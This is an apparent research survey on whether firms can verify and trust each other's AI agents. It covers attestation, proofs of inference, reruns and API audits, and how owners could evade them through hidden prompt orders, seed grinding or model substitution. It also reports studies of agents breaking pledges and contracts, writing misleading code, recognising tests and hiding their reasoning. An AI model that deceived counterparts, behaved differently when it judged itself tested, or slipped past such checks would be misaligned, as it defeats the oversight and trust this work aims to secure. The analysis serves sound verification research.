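Attackers cannot see some security measures, however long they watch. A uniformed guard at the entrance is easy to see, but an attacker may be unable to tell which of two hidden posts a plain-clothes guard has taken. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, groups together the defender's actions that look the same to an observer. The defender can establish a record of how often it uses each group, but not of which actions it chooses within a group, so there it will choose whichever action suits it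 best.

Conitzer's example has four actions for the leader.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the follower sees nothing, the leader plays *a*, its best action whatever the follower does, and earns 2. If the follower can learn the probability of every action, the leader can play *a* and *b* with probability 1/2 each. The follower is then willing to play left, and the leader earns 6.5.

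Now suppose *a* and *b* look the same to the follower, and so do *c* and *d*. A promise to play *b* isn't credible, because the leader could play *a* instead without being noticed. Undetectable deviations like this also prevented cooperation between programs. But the leader can still commit to playing *c* or *d* half the time. If the follower plays left and right equally often, *c* and *d* earn the leader the same, so it has no reason to play *c* instead of *d*. If the leader plays *a* and *d* half the time each, the follower is also indifferent between left and right, and so is willing to play them equally often. The leader earns 4.5 from *a* and 2.5 from *d*, or 3.5 on average. Partial visibility gains the leader 1.5 points, compared with 4.5 from full visibility.

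The leader gets this by playing *d*, which it would never do if the follower couldn't tell the two pairs apart, because *a* is better than *d* against either reply. The follower would see a switch from *d* to *a* but not one from *d* to *c*, so it has to randomize to remove the leader's incentive to play *c*.

Conitzer proves that finding the best strategy of this kind is NP-hard even when each set contains only two actions, whereas an optimal commitment under full visibility is easy to compute. He then adds a trusted mediator, who privately advises both players and publishes the leader's advice after each round. Observers can compare this advice with the visible part of the leader's action, but they still can't tell which action it took within a set.

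## Checking that the disclosed program is the one that runs

Outsiders can't see which program a company's servers are running. A company can publish the weights of an AI agent, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds, and then run another model. The other party sees only the text it produces. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) lists changes that save a provider money and are hard to detect from the text if made only occasionally, such as using a smaller model, more coarsely rounded weights, a cheaper system prompt, less reasoning or a stored answer to a similar question. An owner who wants to break a commitment can also make hidden changes that cause the agent to defect.

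### The parts of a running agent

An agent's behaviour depends on more than its weights. The system prompt gives the agent standing instructions, such as which offers to accept. Tools let it search, pay or call other programs, and memory carries notes from one conversation to the next. A random draw helps choose each token, which is a word or part of a word. The owner can update any of these later.

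| Part | What an owner could do | What a counterpart could check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run another model, or a coarser copy | A hardware attestation, a proof of inference, a rerun or a statistical test |
| System prompt | Add an order to defect | An attestation, proof or rerun that includes the prompt |
| Tools | Replace a tool, or control the data it returns | A hash of the tool's code, and data signed by its source |
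| Memory | Insert a note between conversations | A record that links each state to the one before |
| Sampling randomness | Retry until the agent gives a convenient answer | A random seed that the owner can't choose alone |
| Later updates | Change any part after the check | Fresh evidence for each reply |

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model, so checking credentials isn't enough to confirm that the disclosed program is the one running.

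### Hashes and reproducible builds

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. If the weights are public, a counterpart can compute their hash and compare it with the one the owner announced.

Checking code takes another step because people publish source code but machines run compiled programs. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. If the build is reproducible, the counterpart can compile the published source and compute the hash the running program should have. Otherwise, two programs compiled from the same source can have different hashes, so a mismatch is only weak evidence that the running program came from different source.

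Like CliqueBot, a hash comparison treats a program with a harmless correction as a different program. It also identifies only a file, so the counterpart still needs to know what the machine has loaded. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that compares an agent's model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt with approved versions before each run, and does not start the agent if anything differs. These comparisons run in the same process as the agent. They can protect an owner against tampering, but an owner who wanted to deceive a counterpart could remove them.

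### Attestation by hardware

In attestation, a chip measures the program. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter.

1. The protected area hashes the code and data that it loads.
2. The counterpart sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The processor signs a report containing the hashes and the nonce, with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
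4. The counterpart checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the hashes with those of the disclosed program.

The nonce prevents the owner from sending an old report. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) extends the method to a whole agent. Its system, Omega, measures the agent's code, its models and any adapters, which are small additions that change how a model behaves. When a task finishes, Omega adds measurements of the user's input, the policy and the result, so the report is specific to that task.

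Attestation adds little overhead compared with cryptographic proofs. Song cites measurements from *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) on an H100, a widely used AI chip. Protected execution reduced throughput by 2.9 percent with 64 requests running at once and by 15.4 percent with one.

False alarms come mainly from the list of approved hashes. If an honest owner installs a security patch and the counterpart's list is out of date, the hashes won't match. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence depends on how up to date this list is. A valid report also depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware and on the chip's resistance to attack. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the vendor's declared protection for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

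A report made at launch doesn't cover what happens afterwards. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that attestation has to cover a program's changing state as well as its state at start-up. For example, an agent's memory may hold thousands of messages it has read since the chip measured its code.

### Proofs that an output came from stated weights

*AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes attesting that a machine runs certain code from showing that a certain model produced a certain output. A cryptographic proof can do the second without relying on special hardware.

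1. The owner publishes a fingerprint of the weights, which commits the owner to them.
2. The owner runs the model on a prompt in whole-number arithmetic, so that there is exactly one correct result, and records the intermediate values.
3. The owner commits to this record by hashing it. The hashes then determine random challenges, so the owner can't know the challenges while preparing the record.
4. The challenges combine an enormous number of equations between the recorded values into a few. If any value is wrong, the combined equations almost certainly fail.
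5. The counterpart checks the owner's answers against the commitments, without needing the weights.

A zero-knowledge proof also masks the answers so that they reveal nothing about the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works this way. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes an alternative without zero knowledge. Most of the FlashProve figures below come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

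| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion parameters) |
| Length of text | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Cost of proving, compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overhead ratios use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. Both systems are far faster than their predecessors. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, whereas FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

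The two systems also prove different things. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks one token, the model's most likely continuation of the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. It does not check the random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the sampling and the decision to stop, and cost 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens. The chance of a false proof passing is about one in 10³¹. But Sable's proofs gradually leak the weights, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

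Exact proofs also require the owner to disclose the whole-number version of the model. In Solberg's tests, that version had the same most likely next token as the original model only 86.3 percent of the time. A proof that the whole-number version produced a reply therefore doesn't show what the original would have produced.

Song avoids this by checking random samples of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding errors. The system raised no false alarms in about 3.8 million checks of honest computations on one type of chip. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes sampling further by checking a path of neurons through the model. Because this leaves most of the computation unchecked, checking takes about 12 milliseconds and the proof is about 3.4 MB. An older system, zkLLM, needs 388 seconds to prove a full run of a model with 7 billion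 parameters.

### Running the model again

A counterpart who has the weights can rerun the model and compare the results, but these often differ even when the disclosed model is the one that ran. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers slightly affects the total, and that order depends on the chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. A small difference can change one token, and then everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different replies, even though the model was set to choose its most likely token every time.

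The method compares the two runs one token at a time. A model gives each possible next token a score, and the sampler commonly adds random noise to every score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose "accept" has a score of 2.0 and "decline" 1.5, and the noise adds 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the model writes "decline". If both sides use the same random seed, they add the same noise, and rounding differences can change the result only when two totals are almost equal.

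1. The provider and the verifier agree on a seed, and the provider generates the reply.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which is faster than writing the reply again.
3. At each position, the verifier adds the noise and measures how far the provider's token falls short of the highest total. If the provider had claimed "accept" in the example, the gap would be 0.3.
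4. The verifier averages the gaps and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold set with honest machines.

More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the disclosed model from a copy whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. For one model, ordinary differences between chips masked a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is.

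A provider can also send compressed records of the model's internal activity, which can reveal the use of less precise weights after as few as two tokens. But a provider could write any reply it liked, run the disclosed model over it and send a perfect record, so these records show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it generated the reply. *TOPLOC* uses such records, at 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and reports no errors in detecting changes to models, prompts or precision. Karvonen and colleagues, however, found that it misses small changes in precision, such as rounding, because it uses a single threshold for all models.

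Reruns are simpler if the provider's software always gives the same result for the same input. *LLM-42* (2026) achieves this by replaying short stretches of recent tokens and correcting any that differ before the user sees them. The verifier can then check for an exact match, but it still needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed.

Honest owners can also fail these tests because of bugs in their own software. Karvonen and colleagues mention one at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped the model from choosing its most likely tokens. An alarm would have been correct about the software. But if the agent still intended to cooperate, a partner who defected in response would have punished an innocent player, so for cooperation this counts as a false alarm.

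### Testing an interface from outside

Many providers won't share a seed or the full prompt, but a counterpart can still compare their replies with what the disclosed model tends to write. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) checks whether the replies rank among the disclosed model's own as they would if that model had written them. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the added problem that honest providers use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts.

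1. The counterpart sends about 200 prompts and collects the replies.
2. It runs the disclosed model on its own machine to measure how surprising each reply is, compared with what that model typically writes.
3. It adjusts the assumed temperature until the replies are about as surprising as expected overall, which absorbs harmless differences between providers.
4. It counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider would produce.

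The paper tested 26 honest services offering two open models, and the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9 percent. When a dishonest provider sent a tenth of requests to another model, the detection rate was at least 69 percent in 13 of 16 cases, but it ranged from zero to 100 percent depending on the substitute. A test of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes of computing. The rank-based test detected none of these substitutions once its threshold allowed for the same differences among honest services.

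A provider may also recognise the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes providers that detect test questions and answer them with the advertised model, or randomly mix its replies with those of a substitute model. The measured detection rates apply only if the test's requests look like ordinary ones.

### From error rates to cooperation

Suppose two firms let their agents settle a single deal with the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. Each agent is programmed to test the other firm's service first and to cooperate unless the test raises an alarm. The test has to be part of the program because a firm that was sure of its partner and free to choose would skip the test and save the 16 cents it costs. Cooperation is an equilibrium only if q is at least 1/5 + 4p/5, where q is the detection rate and p is the false-alarm rate.

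A firm could cheat by sending a tenth of its requests, including the deal, to a substitute model that defects. If a tenth of the test's requests also go to the substitute, the rates measured in *API-TAIL* give these results.

| Disclosed model | Substitute | p | q needed | q measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, long replies | Gemma-4-26B | 6.9% | 25.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short replies | Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | 3.5% | 22.8% | 33% |
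| Qwen3.8-27B, long replies | Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | 0.2% | 20.2% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long replies | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0.2% | 20.2% | 0% |

The test supports cooperation against the first three substitutions but not the last, whose detection rate stays at zero even when the number of requests is doubled to 400. Since a cheating firm can choose its substitute, cooperation depends on the lowest detection rate, not the average. The firm can also substitute less often. In the third row, sending only a twentieth of requests to the other model lowers q to 19 percent, which is slightly too low to support cooperation.

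Now suppose each firm receives a flawless attestation of the other's weights, so p is zero and q is 100 percent for any change of model. A firm that switched to a defecting model would earn 1 instead of 5. But the attestation doesn't cover the system prompt, and the firm adds a line telling the agent to defect in this deal. The attestation looks exactly as it would for an honest agent, so for this change q equals p. The requirement becomes

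p ≥ 1/5 + 4p/5,

which fails for every p below 1. With no false alarms, the firm earns 6 instead of 5, and a more exact check of the weights can't change that.

If the prompt can produce either action from these weights, the extra line is an undetectable deviation in the sense of Duclaux and colleagues, so both firms defect in every pure equilibrium. The statistical test also doesn't flag the line, by design, because it counts a default system prompt as a legitimate difference between honest providers.

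### Other ways around a check

The firms could close this gap by publishing their prompts and including them in the attestation. But a prompt may contain secrets, such as the highest price the agent will pay. Song therefore has the provider commit to a hidden prompt along with the weights. This proves that the prompt hasn't changed since then, but it could have contained an order to defect from the start. A firm could instead publish the instructions and hide only the price, much as DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest storing private information apart from the strategy. The hidden part would have to accept only a number, because otherwise the firm could put an order to defect there.

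Tools and memory give the owner similar opportunities. A tool whose code is exactly as disclosed may still fetch data from a server that the owner controls, and that data could contain an instruction to defect. Song states that the proofs don't cover whether a tool's output is true. An agent that has passed every check can also hand the decision to another agent that hasn't, and *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* doesn't recheck agents that a request reaches later. Song's scheme protects memory by linking each turn of a conversation to the encrypted state left by the previous turn, so the owner can't insert a note between turns undetected.

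Random sampling gives an owner another way to cheat without changing the program. If an agent cooperates 99 percent of the time and its owner chooses the seed, the owner can find a seed that makes the agent defect after about 100 tries on average, then send that reply. Rerunning the program with that seed reproduces every token, so the reply passes the check. In Solberg's system, the seed depends on a random number from the client, so the owner cannot choose it.

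Checks designed to catch cost-cutting can miss a change to one decisive word. A provider saves little by altering a single token, but a firm can defect by changing "accept" to "decline". Under the default settings in Song's system, a provider could replace almost half the tokens in every reply and still pass. If a check covered 105 random tokens in a reply of 1,000, it would catch a single altered token only about 10 percent of the time. Cooperation requires a detection rate of at least 20 percent, even without false alarms. A provider who could retry in private until the sample missed that token would never be caught. Karvonen and colleagues likewise average over many tokens because a single token usually provides too little evidence. An exact proof of the whole reply is therefore much more valuable than a sampled one when a deal depends on a single word.

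Using several checks together increases false alarms slightly. If five independent checks each have a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, about 4.9 percent of honest agents set off at least one. The detection rate needed for cooperation rises from 20.8 percent with one check to 23.9 percent with five, so a counterpart loses little by adding a reliable check for a part that the owner could otherwise change unseen.

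## Whether what AI agents say and show predicts what they do

A firm may have verified every part of another firm's agent, from its weights to its memory, and still not know what the agent will do, because nobody can work out a language model's behaviour just by reading its weights. The firm has to rely on other evidence, such as what the agent promises, the code it writes, how it behaves in tests and what it writes while reasoning. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover all of these, but most measure how often agents break their word, and few measure how well a counterpart can predict which agents will do so.

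### Pledges and contracts

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told nine language models that they had publicly announced an action in a game with two to four other players, then asked for their actual choice. The announcements were not binding, and the models broke them in 56.6 percent of cases on average, with rates ranging from 29 percent for a small Qwen model to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

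These figures may overstate how often agents break promises that matter, because the researchers assigned the announcements and tested every possible combination. In one game, each player loses $5 if nobody volunteers for a task. If all the players have announced that they won't volunteer, one who breaks that promise helps everyone. The models broke their promises in 73 percent of the cases where they could gain without hurting the group, but in only 38 percent of the cases where they could gain at the group's expense.

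In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents choose their own announcements. In each of ten rounds, five players wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When all five were Claude Opus 4.6, they kept every announcement in one game and broke 62 percent of them in another. GPT-5.2 broke from 15 to 97 percent, depending on the game, and Llama-4-Maverick from 10 to 99 percent. An agent's model is therefore a poor guide to whether it will do what it announces in a new situation.

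A breach rate is also a poor measure of how much an announcement reveals. An announcement is informative only if agents who will cooperate announce something different from agents who won't. In one of the games, five diners split a bill. Each earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but a diner who alone orders the expensive dish earns 6.8 and leaves the others with 1.8. Groups of GPT-5.2 and groups of Llama both broke more than 96 percent of their announcements. The GPT agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, while the Llama agents did the reverse. Anyone who knew which dish a group usually ordered could have predicted nearly every order without hearing the announcements.

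Accurate announcements don't guarantee cooperation either. When GPT and Claude agents dined together, at first both announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90 percent of the time. By the fourth round they announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but they still earned 2 each. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, compared with 2.62 for each Claude agent, because it acted as if their announcements were binding.

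Agents also break agreements they have formally accepted. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, simulated eleven-week supply contracts with alternating payments and deliveries. They had three models carry out 180 contracts against scripted partners who complied for as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, which typically withheld the last payment once it had all the goods. Easier terms made little difference. But the researchers had told the models only to maximise their own payoff. When they also instructed the models not to break the contract first, or told them that they would deal with the partner again, the rates fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent.

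Some promises fail because the agent can't keep them, even if it has no incentive to break them. For example, an agent that keeps no memory between conversations can't honour a promise to check back next week, however sincere the promise sounds. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that an agent's deployment makes impossible to keep from the start. A counterpart who verified the agent's tools and memory could spot such a promise in advance. It is harder to tell in advance whether an agent will break a promise it is able to keep.

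### Code and written strategies

If an agent acts through a short program, its counterpart can read the program instead of trusting a pledge. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models did worse on programs that randomize.

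An accuracy of 88 percent is compatible with very different values of p and q. If half the programs were cooperative, p and 1 − q would add up to 24 percent, and the condition for cooperation in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, q ≥ 1/5 + 4p/5, would hold however the errors were divided between p and 1 − q. But if only 12 percent of the programs ever defected, a reader could reach the same accuracy by calling every program cooperative, in which case q would be zero and the condition would fail.

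A harder problem is that nobody wrote these programs to fool a language model. In a second experiment, Kimi K2 agents wrote programs over ten rounds and could read the opponent's previous program before writing their next. Only agents instructed to deceive often wrote code meant mainly to mislead. They didn't earn much more than their opponents, but when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round and later relied more on the history of play.

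Most agents follow instructions in ordinary language, which other agents can read. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, wrote nine strategies in prose, such as sharing money only with recipients who would share in return. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what each would do in all 81 pairings. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of these decisions and Claude Fable 5 with 78, and every disagreement was over a borderline case. In this game, receiving a share is worth about five times what it costs to give one, so a cooperative player has good reason to write a strategy that others won't misread.

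However, in Glass's game the same model reads a strategy and carries it out, so the action can't differ from the reader's interpretation. Agreement of 94 to 98 percent between readers shows that they understand written strategies in the same way, but not that an agent will follow the strategy it publishes. Many of the agents with contracts broke terms they had accepted.

### Similarity scores

An agent might also predict its counterpart's behavior from how alike they are. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) model this with *b*, the probability that if one agent changes its plan, the other makes the same change. Suppose both agents intend to cooperate, with the usual payoffs. An agent that switches to defection earns 1 if the other switches too and 6 if it doesn't, or 6 − 5*b* on average. Cooperating earns 5, so switching earns no more than cooperating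 if *b* is at least 20 percent. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since one agent's choice is only evidence about the other's and doesn't cause it. This model also differs from the one with a noisy measure of difference, in which players commit to programs before they see the measure.

Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar they were to their opponent in a single Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs require *b* to exceed one half. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models defected at a score of zero and cooperated at 100 percent, switching somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, but never at 100 percent.

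The source of the score had little effect on what the models did. When the researchers said it measured agreement between random coin tosses or die rolls, only two of the five models in this part of the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, mostly disregarded it. Even these two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. An agent that responds to any high number is easy to exploit, because an opponent can invent one.

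Scores based on real behaviour worked better in some cases. When the researchers compared the models' answers to moral questions and personality tests and gave them the resulting scores before they played, the models achieved about 72 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. They achieved almost none of it when the scores were based on a difficult academic exam, on which their answers differed much more.

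An owner can privately tell an agent to defect in one deal without changing any of these scores. The agent can still answer the moral questions as before, so the order to defect is an undetectable deviation. The risk is greatest between agents that share a model, because their scores will be high whatever their owners have told them. Kundu and colleagues note that exact copies are rare, since they need the same prompt and surrounding software as well as the same model.

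### Behaviour in tests

A counterpart can run an agent through practice deals to see whether it cooperates. This works only if the agent behaves the same way when the deal is real. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness."

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and asked them which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

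Suppose an agent defects only when it believes a deal is real. It recognises nine tests in ten, so a single test exposes it only 10 percent of the time. It also mistakes one real deal in ten for a test. These rates correspond to a score of 0.9. With the usual payoffs and no false alarms, its owner earns 5.4 on average, more than the 5 from honest cooperation. If the agent recognised every test, q would equal p, and testing would reveal nothing about it.

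If mistakes are independent across tests, running ten tests raises the detection rate to 65 percent and lowers the owner's average payoff to below 3. But if all ten share a telltale feature, such as an implausible company name, they may be no better than one test.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it. Evidence on whether models act on it is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes an experiment in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being in a test, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open-weight models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed the answers little or not at all. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse,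 because nothing is at stake. An agent that would have cooperated in a real deal then fails the test, which raises p.

Developers often check whether a model remarks that it may be in a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because it made such remarks too often for the results to be reliable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the rate of these remarks was similar in safety tests and in real use, except in a test of attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The developers caution that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In another study, researchers trained a model to annotate its code in a certain way only during tests, and the annotations sometimes appeared when the model had written nothing about a test.

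### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can reveal a planned defection. In the games where models chose what to announce, their private plans often showed that they would break their word. In the games where GPT-5.2 and Llama broke their word most often, more than 90 percent of the breaches were already in the plan. But in the game that needed a volunteer, only 4.5 percent of GPT-5.2's breaches were in its plan.

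The agents' reasoning was much less revealing in the experiment with assigned announcements. A language model reviewed 20,428 breaches and found that most models usually didn't acknowledge in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. The two results are compatible, because in the other experiment the researchers asked for a plan and showed it to the agent again before it acted. A counterpart could also ask for a plan, but an agent that expects its counterpart to read the plan has a reason to write one that looks harmless.

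The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to what frontier models do. These models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps, and they have more control over what their reasoning shows. A month earlier, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had found that the ability to reason without writing it down grows with improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of text.

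### Whether AI agents are easier to read than people

Several of these researchers see transparency as a special advantage of AI agents. Two agents may run on the same model, and an agent that acts through a program can let others inspect that program. A counterpart with a complete copy of an agent can also test it on the deal many times without the agent remembering the tests, which is impossible with a human negotiator.

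But as Duclaux and colleagues point out, agents seldom have this much access to each other. The experiments above also show that the same model can be reliable in one game and unreliable in the next, and that a single instruction can greatly change how often it breaks contracts. Levine and Pesendorfer argued that people keep to their rules of thumb partly because changing them takes effort, but an owner can change an agent's instructions in seconds, and the agent will show no sign of unease.

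The advantage is therefore real only if the counterpart receives the whole agent, including its prompt, and can run it under conditions that the agent can't distinguish from a real deal. Without the prompt, the counterpart is testing a different agent, no matter how many times it runs the test. In most dealings today, a firm probably has better evidence about a supplier it has known for ten years than about that supplier's new AI agent.

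### What would fix p and q

To measure p and q, researchers would need one group of agents whose owners want them to keep a commitment, and another whose owners want to break it unnoticed. A reader who didn't know which group each agent belonged to would examine the evidence and flag suspicious agents. The share flagged in the first group is p, and the share flagged in the second is q. The second group should include agents with the best disguises owners can devise, because a cheating owner will choose the disguise that works best. Tests for substituted models already come close to this design, but the evidence in this section lacks important parts of it.

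| Evidence | What researchers have measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges | How often agents break them | Whether agents that will break a pledge announce something different |
| Code | Overall accuracy on ordinary programs | Separate error rates, and programs written to fool the reader |
| Similarity scores | How agents respond to a score | How far the score drops when an owner secretly orders a defection |
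| Test behaviour | How well models recognise tests | How much their behaviour changes when they do |
| Written reasoning | How often it acknowledges a breach | How often an honest agent's reasoning looks suspicious |

An agent's record with earlier contracts comes closest to supplying both numbers. In Sajja and Zimmermann's simulations, prices, spoilage and delivery losses were partly random. Even a program designed to comply violated the contract in 2.8 percent of its games as a supplier. Against a customer who complied, Claude Opus 5 violated the contract in 41.7 percent of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 28.9 percent and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16.1 percent.

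Suppose a firm says it uses the compliant program but secretly uses one of these models, which will defect in a later deal with the usual payoffs. If the other firm sees the record of one earlier contract, p is 2.8 percent and q must be at least 22.2 percent. The record would deter the firm from using Claude or GPT, but not Gemini. With two contracts on record and independent violations, p is about 5.5 percent and q must be at least 24.4 percent. Gemini's detection rate rises to 29.6 percent, which is enough.

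But the firm could tell its agent to honour contracts while it builds a record, then remove the instruction before the deal that matters. With instructions or incentives to comply, the models broke the contract first in at most 13.1 percent of games, so examining a single contract would no longer be enough to deter any of them. If an agent complied as reliably as the honest program during this period, it would leave the same record, however many contracts the other firm examined.
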